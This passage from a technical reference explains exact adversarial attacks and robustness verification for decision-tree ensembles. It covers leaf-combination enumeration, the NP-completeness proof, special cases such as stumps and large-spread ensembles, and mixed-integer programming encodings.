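An ensemble can also be less robust than each of its trees. Suppose one tree gives −3 up to x₁ = 0.1 and −1 beyond it, while another gives +2 everywhere nearby. The sum changes from −1 to +1 at x₁ = 0.1, but neither tree's score changes sign there, so an attacker who studied the trees separately would miss the change.

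### The exact region-based attack

The attack of Yang and colleagues treats each leaf combination as the attack on a single tree treated each leaf:

1. Run x through the ensemble and record its label.
2. For each leaf combination, add up the leaf scores and work out the label. Skip the combination if this is the label of x.
3. Collect the inequalities of its leaves. Skip the combination if no input satisfies them all.
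4. Find the point of the region nearest to x, as for a single leaf.
5. Return the closest of these points and its distance, r.

If steps 2 and 3 leave no combinations, the model gives the same label to every input and the radius is infinite.

The distance r is the robustness radius because no adversarial input is closer than r to x. Any adversarial input z belongs to exactly one leaf combination. Step 2 keeps this combination because its label differs from that of x, and step 3 keeps it because it contains z. Step 4 then finds a point in it at least as close to x as z is, so z is at least r away from x.

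The remaining step is to show that adversarial inputs exist at distance r or arbitrarily close to it. Yang and colleagues' proof assumes that the nearest point is inside its region, where it has the required label. But with strict inequalities, the solver may return a point on an excluded edge, such as (2.2, 1.8) in the example. In that case, every point on the line segment from the solver's point to any point inside the region, except the starting point, satisfies all the inequalities, including the strict ones. The segment therefore contains adversarial inputs at distances arbitrarily close to r.

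This last step needs a point w, so it fails if the region is empty. The check in step 3 is therefore necessary for a correct answer, and it also saves time.

With s regions and at most m inequalities per region, the running time is s · poly(m, d) for L1, L2 and L∞, where poly(m, d) is the polynomial factor mentioned for single trees. For a tree ensemble, s is at most L^T and m is at most TD. Yang and colleagues' proof assumes only that the regions are polyhedra with constant labels, so it also covers the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest of n training points. That classifier has n regions, each with n − 1 inequalities.

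A corollary is that the attack runs in time polynomial in the size of the training set if the number of trees is constant and their depth and number of leaves grow at most polynomially. The number of trees is the exponent, however, so the attack quickly becomes impractical as trees are added. Three trees with 32 leaves each have 32,768 combinations. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) gives the example of 10 trees with 64 leaves each, which have about 10^18. Checking them all at a million per second would take more than 30,000 years.

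### Several classes and targeted attacks

With more than two classes, the total for each class is still constant within a leaf combination, so the attack and its proof stay the same.

The attack can usually ignore what the model does with the totals afterwards. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) explains that a random forest divides them by the number of trees, and that boosted classifiers often turn them into probabilities with the softmax function. Neither operation changes which class comes first. However, the attack has to break ties by the same rule as the model it is analysing, or it will give some combinations the wrong label. This matters especially when every tree casts one whole vote. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), a paper on replacing an ensemble with a single equivalent tree, breaks ties in favour of the smaller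 index.

A targeted attack keeps only the combinations whose label is the target class. Many boosted models have a separate group of trees for each class, and for these, comparing two classes at a time can take less computation. Chen and colleagues combine the K trees of the current class with the K trees of one rival class and reverse the signs of the leaf values in one group. This gives an ordinary two-class ensemble whose sum changes sign where the rival's score overtakes the current class's score. With ten classes, this means solving nine problems with at most L^(2K) combinations each, instead of one with up to L^(10K). The smallest of the nine distances is the robustness radius, because the prediction changes as soon as any rival's score overtakes the current class's score.

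However, the distance for one rival is only a lower bound on the distance for a targeted attack. Suppose a loan model's totals at some point are 2 for "refused", 3 for "approved" and 5 for "refer to a manager". "Approved" has overtaken "refused", but the model still doesn't approve the loan. An exact targeted attack has to require that the target beats every other class, so the problem must include the remaining trees again.

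### Recognising an empty combination

For boxes, checking whether a combination is empty takes only comparisons. For each feature, the program takes the largest of the lower ends and the smallest of the upper ends. If that lower end is at least as large as that upper end for any feature, the combination is empty. In the example, A2 requires x₁ > 1.1 and C1 requires x₁ ≤ 0.5, so both combinations that contain A2 and C1 are empty.

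For oblique splits, the usual check is a linear program. The solver searches for a point that satisfies all the inequalities and reports infeasibility if none exists. Combination A3B1C1 requires x₁ + x₂ > 4, x₂ ≤ 1.8 and x₁ ≤ 0.5. Adding the last two gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.3, which contradicts the first. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever linear inequalities have no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like this one. A solver can return the weights, which makes it easy to verify that the region is empty. Each pair of these three leaves overlaps, so checking pairs would not have found the conflict.

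Replacing > with ≥ for the solver can make an empty combination of leaves look non-empty. Suppose two trees both test whether x₁ ≤ 0.5. The first gives +1 if so and −2 otherwise, while the second gives −2 if so and +1 otherwise. The sum is −1 for every input, so no adversarial input exists. But combining the two +1 leaves requires x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ > 0.5, and after the replacement the solver finds the point x₁ = 0.5. The attack would then wrongly report that point as adversarial. This is a practical concern because trees trained on the same data can easily share a threshold.

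A margin variable solves the problem. Gu and Koenker (2018), in *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients*, need the same check for a problem in econometrics, and they maximise the margin by which a point satisfies the inequalities. For a leaf combination, only the strict inequalities need a margin, so the program is:

maximise ε subject to A⁺z ≤ b⁺, A⁻z ≥ b⁻ + ε and 0 ≤ ε ≤ 1,

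where the matrices and vectors now contain the inequalities of all T leaves, and b⁻ + ε means adding ε to every entry of b⁻. The combination is non-empty exactly when the program has a solution with ε > 0. With the shared threshold above, the best possible ε is 0. The upper limit of 1 is arbitrary and only prevents ε from growing without bound.

### Dropping partial combinations early

If two leaves conflict, every combination that contains both is empty. A program can avoid most of the repeated work of checking such combinations by adding one tree at a time. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, describe such a procedure. It starts with a list of the first tree's leaf regions. For each further tree, it intersects every region on the list with every leaf of that tree and keeps the non-empty results. Adding a leaf can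 never enlarge a region, so an empty combination stays empty and can be dropped. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, prove for axis-parallel trees that this kind of search reaches every non-empty combination and no others.

Every non-empty partial combination can also be extended, because the leaves of the next tree cover the whole space and at least one of them must overlap it. The list therefore never gets shorter as trees are added, so it is never longer than the final list. If the final list has R combinations, the procedure makes at most R × L checks per tree, or R × L × T in total. Its running time depends on R, which may be far below L^T.

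The order in which the trees are added affects the number of checks. In the example, the order A, B, C takes 6 checks to add tree B and 12 to add tree C, for a total of 18. The order A, C, B takes 6 + 10 = 16 checks because it drops the pair A2C1 before tree B is added.

Storing the whole list can take too much memory. A depth-first search completes one combination before going back to try the next leaf, so it stores only the current partial combination. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) show in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* that the memory their tool VoTE needs for such a search grows only linearly with the number of trees.

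An attack can drop many non-empty combinations as well, because it only needs the nearest one with a different label. There are two reasons to drop a partial combination:

- Its distance from x is already at least as large as the smallest distance found so far. Adding leaves can only increase the distance.
- No choice of the remaining leaves can change the decision. To check this, the program adds the highest score that each remaining tree could still contribute. Devos and colleagues count only leaves that overlap the partial combination, which gives a tighter bound.

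In the L∞ attack on the example, the distances from (2, 1) to A1, A2 and A3 are 0.9, 0 and 0.5. Leaf A2 overlaps both leaves of tree B but only leaf C2 of tree C, so the highest possible sum is −2 + 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, and the program drops A2. It then tries A3, the next nearest leaf. The pair A3B1 overlaps only C2, which again gives −1.5, so the program drops it too. The pair A3B2 is 0.8 away. Adding C2 keeps the distance at 0.8 and gives a positive sum, while adding C1 raises the distance to 2.5. The best distance is now 0.8, and A1 is 0.9 away, so the program can drop A1 and all its extensions after completing two of the twelve combinations.

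To check only whether an adversarial input lies within a fixed distance, the program can remove unreachable leaves before combining any. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* removes every branch whose conditions conflict with the inputs being checked. For example, suppose we want to know whether an L∞ change of at most 0.6 can alter the decision at (2, 1). Then x₁ stays between 1.4 and 2.6 and x₂ between 0.4 and 1.6, which rules out A1, B2 and C1. Only the combinations A2B1C2 and A3B1C2 remain. Both are negative, so no such change can alter the decision.

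The saving can be large. In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tried to list all non-empty combinations for models with trees of depth 10, trained on MNIST images. They succeeded with four trees but gave up on five after 72 hours. On the same data, they checked a forest of 25 such trees on the whole test set of some 10,500 images in about 20 minutes, allowing changes of only one grey level per pixel, within one 5 × 5 window at a time.

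They also found that visiting the smaller of a node's two child regions first made these image checks between 2.8 and 12.1 times as fast as always going left or always going right. The speedup probably comes more from finding counterexamples sooner than from avoiding empty combinations, since a robustness check can stop at the first counterexample. When they verified a property that held for every input of a collision-detection model, the search had to cover everything, and the same ordering made it at most 1.2 times as fast.

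### How many combinations can exist

A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has 32^100, or about 3 × 10^150, leaf combinations. Geometry can restrict the number of non-empty combinations to far fewer.

When splits are axis-parallel and the trees use kⱼ different thresholds on feature j, those thresholds cut its axis into kⱼ + 1 intervals. The thresholds on all features form a grid with (k₁ + 1) × … × (k_d + 1) cells. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* uses the fact that an ensemble's decision is constant inside each cell. All inputs in a cell pass the same tests and so belong to the same leaf combination, so there are at most as many non-empty combinations as cells. A binary tree with 32 leaves has 31 tests, so the forest has at most 3,100 thresholds. If all 3,100 are spread evenly over two features, the grid has 1,551 × 1,551 cells, or about 2.4 million.

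Oblique splits do not form a grid, but their boundaries still cut the space into a limited number of cells. With two features, each boundary is a line. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, so it passes through at most k cells and cuts each of them in two. Starting from one cell, n lines therefore create at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) cells. For n hyperplanes in d dimensions, Gu and Koenker give the general bound, which they trace to a paper by Buck from 1943:

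C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of n. Arrangements reach this bound when the hyperplanes are in general position, so that no two are parallel and no more of them than necessary meet at any point.

The three-tree example has four boundaries: x₁ + x₂ = 4, x₁ = 1.1, x₂ = 1.8 and x₁ = 0.5. Four lines divide the plane into at most 11 cells, but these four create 10 because two of them are parallel. Only 9 combinations are non-empty, because tree A applies the test x₁ ≤ 1.1 only where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. Where x₁ + x₂ > 4, the line x₁ = 1.1 separates two cells that belong to the same combination.

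For the forest with 3,100 tests, the two bounds grow quickly with the number of features:

| Features | Grid cells, thresholds spread evenly | Cells for oblique splits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 × 10^6 | 4.8 × 10^6 |
| 5 | 9.2 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| 20 | 7.3 × 10^43 | 2.6 × 10^51 |
| 100 | 3.3 × 10^150 | more than L^T |

With 100 features, the grid has 32^100 cells, which equals L^T, so the bound no longer helps. A forest can have that many regions if each tree tests a different single feature, because then no two trees can conflict and every combination of leaves is non-empty.

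For a fixed number of features, however, both bounds are polynomial in the number of tests. The tree-by-tree procedure can therefore carry out the exact attack in time polynomial in the number of trees, although the general problem is NP-hard. Specialised algorithms can also enumerate the cells directly. *Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques* (2022) dates the first one whose running time depends on the number of cells that exist to 1996. For t hyperplanes in d dimensions, it solves on the order of t × d linear programs per cell. With a few thousand tests, this takes a lot of computation but is possible for two features, and is impractical for 20.

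Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani counted the non-empty leaf combinations in models that detect vehicle collisions from six features. The count rose with every tree they added, but by a smaller factor each time, and it stayed far below the theoretical maximum. On MNIST, which has 784 features, the growth did not slow in the few models they could count. They attribute the difference to trees rarely sharing features when there are so many to choose from.

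Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted regions for random forests on several small datasets. The number passed a million after a handful of trees with axis-parallel splits, but grew much more slowly, though still exponentially, with oblique splits. The slower growth is probably due to smaller trees rather than geometry, since the geometric bound is higher for oblique splits. They grew the axis-parallel trees fully but limited the oblique ones to a depth of 8. In their later experiments on breast cancer data, the average tree had about 52 leaves with axis-parallel splits and about 6 with oblique ones.

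Yang and colleagues report that most potential regions were empty in random forests trained on real datasets, but give no figures. Even if only one combination in a billion gave a non-empty region, a forest with 3 × 10^150 combinations would still have about 3 × 10^141 regions to search.

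## Deciding when an exact answer is affordable

No exact attack can be fast on every tree ensemble unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The proof relies on a few properties of the ensemble, and models that lack one of them are often easy to attack exactly.

### The proof of NP-completeness

Kantchelian and colleagues start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or", as in "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A formula with m clauses becomes an ensemble of m trees:

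1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's variables one after another. Exactly one path makes the clause false, because all of its parts have to be false at once.
3. The leaf at the end of that path has a score of −m, and every other leaf has a score of +1.

If k clauses are false at some input, k trees output −m and the other m − k output +1, so the sum is m − k(m + 1). This is m when every clause is true and at most −1 otherwise.

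Take the clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or b or not c", so that m = 2:

| a | b | c | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| true | false | true | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| the other six assignments | | | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Any satisfying assignment gives a positive input. For example, making only b true gives (0, 1, 0), where the sum is +2. Conversely, any positive input gives a satisfying assignment. The sum is also +2 at (0.7, 0.1, 0.3), where a is true and b and c are false, and both clauses hold. If a formula has no satisfying assignment, the ensemble is negative everywhere. With the clauses "a" and "not a", for example, one tree gives +1 and the other gives −2 on every input, so the sum is always −1.

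An exact attack could therefore solve 3-SAT. It would start at an input that makes one clause false, where the decision is negative. Such an input is easy to find. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the robustness radius at that input is finite, whichever norm is used. The argument also rules out a fast approximate attack that always comes within a fixed factor of the radius, such as 100, because that attack would still have to distinguish finite radii from infinite ones.

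Checking a proposed adversarial input only requires running it through the trees, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. The reduction shows that this problem is NP-complete. The proof uses trees of depth three, but Wang and colleagues put the boundary for hardness at depth two.

### What the proof leaves open

NP-completeness describes the worst case as ensembles grow, so it doesn't determine the running time for a particular forest of 100 trees. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles from ordinary training methods may be easy to attack in practice.

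The difficulty can vary greatly between inputs to the same model. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) ran SILVA, an exact verifier for L∞ perturbations, on a random forest of 101 trees, with depth up to 6, that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. Of about 4,200 test images, 434 were still unsettled after one second each, 190 after a minute and 166 after three minutes. Raising the limit to ten minutes settled none of those 166.

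Running time can also vary between datasets. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) ran SILVA on boosted models. It needed at most 4 seconds for 500 images of digits, but up to 3,448 seconds for 500 images of clothing with the same number of pixels. The models may have differed in size, but the researchers had no clear explanation for the gap.

The formulas in the proof require many trees, many features, more than one test per tree, and trees that share features. For axis-parallel splits under L∞, removing any one of these conditions makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

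### Few trees or few features

An ensemble of T trees with L leaves each has at most L^T leaf combinations, so for any fixed T the attack runs in time polynomial in L. Doubling L multiplies the maximum number of combinations by 8 for three trees and by 1,024 for ten.

For a fixed number of features, the number of non-empty regions grows at most polynomially with the number of tests. The degree of the polynomial is the number of features, so doubling the number of tests multiplies the bound by about 4 for two features and about 32 for five.

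Only features that the attacker can change count towards this exponent. If an attacker can alter only two of a model's 50 features, the other 48 keep their values, so the result of every test on them is known. The remaining ensemble depends on two features and may be small enough to enumerate even if the full model is not.

### Trees with a single test

A decision stump is a tree of depth one, with one test and two leaves. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows that checking an ensemble of T axis-parallel stumps at a fixed L∞ distance takes only O(T log T) time.

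Each stump depends on one feature, so the ensemble's score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Under L∞, each feature can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The program can therefore find the best value of each feature separately and add up the results. Sorting the thresholds takes most of the running time.

The three-tree model at the start of this reference consists of stumps. Trees 1 and 3 test x₁, and their combined score is −2 up to 0.5, 0 between 0.5 and 0.7, and +2 above 0.7. Tree 2 tests x₂ and scores −1 up to 0.5 and +1 above 0.5. From the input (0.2, 0.2), changing each feature by up to 0.4 lets both reach 0.6. The highest total is then 0 + 1 = +1, so the decision can turn positive. If each feature can change by only 0.25, the highest total is −2 − 1 = −3, so the decision stays negative.

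To find the radius, Andriushchenko and Hein repeat the check at the distance to each threshold, starting with the nearest, which takes O(T² log T) time. A binary search over the sorted distances would need about log₂ T checks, because any attack that succeeds within one budget also succeeds within a larger one.

This method does not carry over to oblique splits, where one test involves several features. Exact attacks on ensembles of oblique stumps are NP-hard under every norm, because a single oblique test can represent a clause of a Boolean formula. If every feature is 0 or 1, "a or b or not c" is true exactly when x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) > 0.5. Suppose the ensemble has one stump per clause, which gives a point when its test holds. For each variable, it also has one stump that gives a point for values below 0.1 and another for values above 0.9. With n variables and m clauses, some input scores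 n + m points exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

For axis-parallel stumps, how hard an exact attack is depends on the norm. Wang and colleagues show that L0 is as easy as L∞. For L0, the program computes the largest change in score that each feature can produce at any value, then applies these changes from largest to smallest. In the example, changing x₁ can raise the score from −3 to 1, so changing one feature is enough.

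Under L1 and L2, the features share one budget, and choosing how to spend it is a knapsack problem. Suppose the score has to change by 7 within an L1 budget of 0.7, and three features offer these changes:

| Feature | Distance to move | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.3 | 3 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 4 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 6 |

Changing feature x₃ lowers the score most per unit of distance, but it leaves a budget of only 0.2, which is too little to cross the threshold of either other feature. The successful attack changes x₁ and x₂. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for every Lp norm with finite p > 0. In their reduction, a knapsack item of weight w and value v becomes a feature whose threshold is w^(1/p) away, and crossing that threshold lowers the score by v.

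This kind of hardness causes little trouble for small ensembles. In 2020, Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 stumps under L1, and an exact MILP averaged at most 0.11 seconds per input. They also built a faster method that rounds distances to a grid, always in the direction that understates robustness. It took about a millisecond or less, and its error rates were at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the exact ones.

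### Large-spread ensembles

Deeper trees are hard to analyse together because a change that flips one tree's prediction can prevent another's from flipping. Suppose x₁ = 11 and an attacker can change it by up to 2. One tree flips if x₁ falls to 10 or below, and another flips if it rises above 12. The attacker can flip either tree but not both.

In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues proposed training ensembles in which this cannot happen. For a largest perturbation size k, they require

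|v − v′| > 2k

for any two thresholds v and v′ that different trees apply to the same feature. Thresholds within one tree can be as close as they like. An attacker can cross a threshold only if it is within k of the input's value, and two such thresholds are at most 2k apart. Each feature can therefore affect at most one tree, so the attacks on different trees use different features and never interfere.

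For T axis-parallel trees that each cast one vote, with T odd, the check at a correctly classified input is:

1. Find the smallest change that makes each tree vote for the wrong class, using the single-tree attack. A tree that is already wrong needs a change of 0.
2. Sort these distances and take the (T + 1)/2 smallest, which are enough for a majority.
3. Combine them into one distance and compare it with k.

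The combined distance is the maximum of the individual trees' distances for L∞, their sum for L0 and L1, and the square root of the sum of their squares for L2. If three trees need changes of 2, 3 and 6, flipping the first two requires a total change of 3 in L∞, 3.61 in L2 and 5 in L1. When the result is at most k, it is the exact robustness radius. Otherwise the radius is larger than k, and the method can't determine it.

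In boosted ensembles the trees have unequal influence, so the trees that need the smallest input change may not be the best ones to attack. For each leaf within reach, the 2024 method computes the distance to the leaf and the gain, which is how far the leaf moves the score towards the other decision. Under L∞, the distances do not add across trees, so the attacker can take the reachable leaf with the highest gain in every tree. Andriushchenko and Hein sum the gains in much the same way as a quick test for ordinary boosted trees. For those trees, the test can prove robustness but not disprove it, because the chosen leaves may not overlap. In a large-spread ensemble they always overlap, so the test is exact.

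Under the other norms, the attacker again faces a knapsack problem, now with at most one leaf per tree. Calzavara and colleagues prove this problem is NP-hard, but they solve it with a table that has one row per tree and one column per unit of budget. This is fast if the budget is a small whole number, as in L0. For L1 and L2, the program first scales the distances to whole numbers, which makes the table very large at high precision. Rounding keeps the table small and misses no attacks, but it can produce false alarms.

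The following table gives the time to check one input at a fixed distance, for axis-parallel splits. N is the total number of nodes, T the number of trees and d the number of features.

| Model | L0 | L1 and L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | N | N | N |
| Depth-one trees | T + d log d | NP-complete | T log T |
| Large-spread, one vote per tree | N + T log T | N + T log T | N + T log T |
| Large-spread, boosted | NP-hard | NP-hard | N |
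| Any ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Ordinary training does not produce large-spread ensembles. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained in 2023, any two trees already broke the condition, often because they had learned the same thresholds. Their method adds trees one at a time and pushes conflicting thresholds apart. The boosted version instead stops later trees from using thresholds too close to earlier ones. These are the accuracies at the largest perturbation size tested in each case, with forests of 101 trees:

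| Dataset | Forest, ordinary | Forest, large-spread for L∞ | Boosted, ordinary | Boosted, large-spread for L∞ | Boosted, large-spread for L0 or L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or dress | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Webspam | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| REWEMA, malware | 0.98 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

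The forests lost up to 0.10 and the boosted models at most 0.03. The 2024 paper suggests that the boosted models lost less because each new tree corrects the weaknesses of the earlier ones.

However, the perturbations in these tests were small, at most 0.015 for the forests and 0.03 for the boosted models under L∞. At k = 0.015, at most 34 trees can use a feature scaled from 0 to 1. At k = 0.3, the size at which Andriushchenko and Hein report their MNIST results, only two can. Under L0, no two trees can share a feature, because the L0 distance between two thresholds is never more than 1. The approach therefore suits data with hundreds of features, like these four datasets, better than credit data with 20.

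Verification was much faster in return. The 2023 method checked the large-spread MNIST forest on the whole test set in 129 seconds. SILVA, with a limit of one minute per image, took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 190 images undecided. But only someone who can retrain the model can get this speedup.

### Solver times measured in 2025

The usual exact method for ordinary ensembles with many features is a general solver. Gerlach and colleagues measured how its running time grows with model size. They trained random forests of 5 to 125 trees, with depths from 3 to 9, and solved the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues with SCIP on a single processor core. For each forest, they searched for the L∞ perturbation size that would change about 10% of its correct predictions, and recorded the total solving time.

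Search time grew steeply with both tree depth and the number of trees. Gerlach and colleagues describe the growth as exponential or a large polynomial, but it isn't clear from their data which it is. Using a tenth of the trees made the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster, depending on the dataset. If the time followed a power of the number of trees, the exponent would therefore range from about 1 to more than 3.

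They suggest saving time by using this to estimate a suitable perturbation size on a smaller forest. On the larger datasets, deeper trees were vulnerable to smaller changes, while the number of trees made little difference beyond a certain point. The smaller forest should therefore have fewer trees than the full model but about the same depth. The estimate can help choose a test distance, but it does not certify the full model.

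A second experiment covered eight kinds of model, each tuned for accuracy and robustness and then verified at a fixed distance. Verification times on the test sets ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds. On any one dataset, the slowest kind of model took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Standard random forests took roughly ten times as long as standard boosted trees. The tuning also changed the depth and number of trees, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from model size and how much from the way boosting chooses its splits.

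The two forest types that were both highly robust and fast to train took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Anyone who verifies every candidate model while tuning may therefore use most of their computing time on the solver.

### Choosing a method

The size limits below are rough, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve exactly. Running a solver on a few dozen inputs with a time limit is a better guide than counting trees. If the solver leaves many of those inputs undecided, an approximation is the realistic choice for the full test set.

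| Model | Features the attacker can change | Norm | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | any number | any | enumerate the leaves |
| Two to four trees with a few dozen leaves each | any number | any | enumerate the leaf combinations |
| More trees | two or three | any | enumerate the non-empty regions, adding one tree at a time |
| Depth-one trees, axis-parallel | any number | L0 or L∞ | special algorithm for stumps |
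| Depth-one trees, axis-parallel | any number | L1 or L2 | general solver, or a knapsack table with rounding |
| Large-spread, one vote per tree | any number | any | special algorithm, exact up to k |
| Large-spread, boosted | any number | L∞ | special algorithm, exact up to k |
| Large-spread, boosted | any number | L0, L1 or L2 | knapsack table |
| Up to about 100 axis-parallel trees of moderate depth | many | any | general solver with a time limit per input |
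| Hundreds of deep trees, or many oblique trees | many | any | approximation |

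## Solving the problem with mixed-integer programming and related solvers

A general solver needs a description of the ensemble in variables and constraints, not a list of leaf combinations. The description's size grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote such a description for ensembles with axis-parallel splits.

### The encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues

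Each distinct test in the ensemble has a binary variable p, which is 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it fails. Trees that contain the same test share its variable. Each leaf has a continuous variable l between 0 and 1, which the constraints force to 1 if the altered input reaches the leaf and to 0 otherwise. The altered input needs no variables of its own, because the decision depends only on which tests the input passes.

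The paper's example is a single tree with two features, x₀ and x₁. The example's objectives imply that p₀ stands for the root's test, x₀ < 2, while p₁ stands for x₀ < 1 and p₂ for x₁ < 1.

| Leaf | Region | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ < 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 ≤ x₀ < 2 | 1 |
| 3 | x₀ ≥ 2 and x₁ < 1 | 1 or −1 |
| 4 | x₀ ≥ 2 and x₁ ≥ 1 | 2 |

The figure caption gives the score of leaf 3 as 1, but the constraint in the text uses −1. The optimum is the same with either score because leaf 3 is too far away to affect it.

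Tests on the same feature cannot take arbitrary values. Any input with x₀ < 1 also has x₀ < 2, so the program needs the constraint p₁ ≤ p₀. For a feature with K thresholds, numbered from lowest to highest, the ordering constraints are

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K.

Within each tree, the leaf variables add up to 1. At the root, the leaves on the true side add up to the root's test variable, and the leaves on the false side make up the rest:

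l₁ + l₂ = p₀ and l₃ + l₄ = 1 − p₀.

Every other node has a pair of inequalities instead. Its test variable must be at least the sum of the leaves on its true side, and at most 1 minus the sum of the leaves on its false side:

l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄.

Equalities would fail at a node that the input never reaches. All the leaf variables below it are 0, so its test variable would have to be both 0 and 1.

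One more constraint changes the decision. The program multiplies each leaf's score by its variable and adds up the results over all trees. If the original sum is negative, the new one must be at least 0:

−2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0.

Under the paper's own rule, a sum of exactly 0 still counts as negative, so a careful implementation should require a small positive sum.

Only the test variables have to be binary. Suppose each is 0 or 1 and the root's test is true. The leaf variables on the root's false side then add up to 0, and since none can be negative, each is 0. The same argument applies at each later node on the path. A single leaf remains, and its variable must be 1 because the tree's total is 1. Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately left the leaf variables continuous. A solver branches only on integer variables, so it has fewer to choose from.

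A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has 3 × 10^150 leaf combinations, but the program for it has at most 3,100 binary variables, 3,200 leaf variables and about 9,400 constraints.

### Turning distances into weights

A feature with K thresholds has K + 1 intervals, numbered 0 to K. Let c_m measure the change needed to move the feature from its original value to the nearest point of interval m. For the interval that already contains the value, c_m is 0. For the others, it is 1 under L0, the distance under L1 and the squared distance under L2, with a small guard value where the interval excludes its nearest end.

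If the feature lies in interval m, the variables p_{m+1} to p_K are 1 and the rest are 0. The expression

c_K + (c₀ − c₁)p₁ + (c₁ − c₂)p₂ + … + (c_{K−1} − c_K)p_K

then equals c_m, because all the other terms cancel. The objective is the sum of these expressions over all features. (The general equations printed in the paper slip by one index partway through, but the objectives for the example are correct.)

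Suppose the original input is x₀ = 0, x₁ = 3. The costs are:

| Interval | L0 | L1 | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ < 1 (original) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ x₀ < 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₀ ≥ 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| x₁ < 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| x₁ ≥ 1 (original) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These give the following objectives:

- L0: minimise 1 − p₁ + p₂
- L1: minimise 2 − p₀ − p₁ + 2p₂
- L2: minimise 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂

For L∞, the program minimises an extra continuous variable b that must be at least as large as each feature's term in the L1 objective. Here the constraints are 2 − p₀ − p₁ ≤ b and 2p₂ ≤ b.

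The original input reaches leaf 1, where the score is −2. The L2 program has its minimum at p₀ = 1, p₁ = 0, p₂ = 0 and l₂ = 1, where the objective is 4 − 3 = 1. The attack therefore moves x₀ from 0 to 1 and leaves x₁ alone, at a distance of 1. The distances to all three candidate leaves confirm this:

| Leaf | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
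| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Leaf 3 is never the nearest, so its disputed score has no effect. Leaves 2 and 4 tie under L0, so a solver may return either.

The L2 objective is linear in the test variables because the program computes the squared distances in advance. The constraints stay the same from one input to the next, except for the required sign of the sum, so someone attacking a whole test set can build them once and then change only that sign and the objective's weights. It is also easy to add other linear constraints, such as one that keeps a group of features mutually exclusive.

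### Extending the encoding to oblique splits

The ordering constraints depend on axis-parallel splits. If two tests use the same feature, passing the one with the lower threshold implies passing the other. Two oblique tests, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 1, usually have no such relation. Their results also don't determine a separate interval for each feature, so the program cannot look up the distance feature by feature.

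An encoding for oblique splits therefore has to include the altered input z, with one continuous variable per feature, and tie it to the choice of leaves. Consider a node that tests whether a·z ≤ b. Let T be the sum of the leaf variables on its true side and F the sum on its false side. The program needs two conditional constraints:

- if T = 1, then a·z ≤ b;
- if F = 1, then a·z ≥ b + ε, where ε is a small margin.

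Many solvers accept such conditions directly, as indicator constraints. The alternative is to write them as ordinary inequalities with large constants, known as big-M constants:

a·z ≤ b + M⁺(1 − T)

a·z ≥ b + ε − M⁻(1 − F)

When T is 1, the first inequality is the test itself. When T is 0, the right-hand side is b + M⁺, and the inequality has no effect as long as M⁺ is large enough. The second works in the same way. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, a·z is at most the sum of the positive weights and at least the sum of the negative ones. The smallest safe constants are therefore

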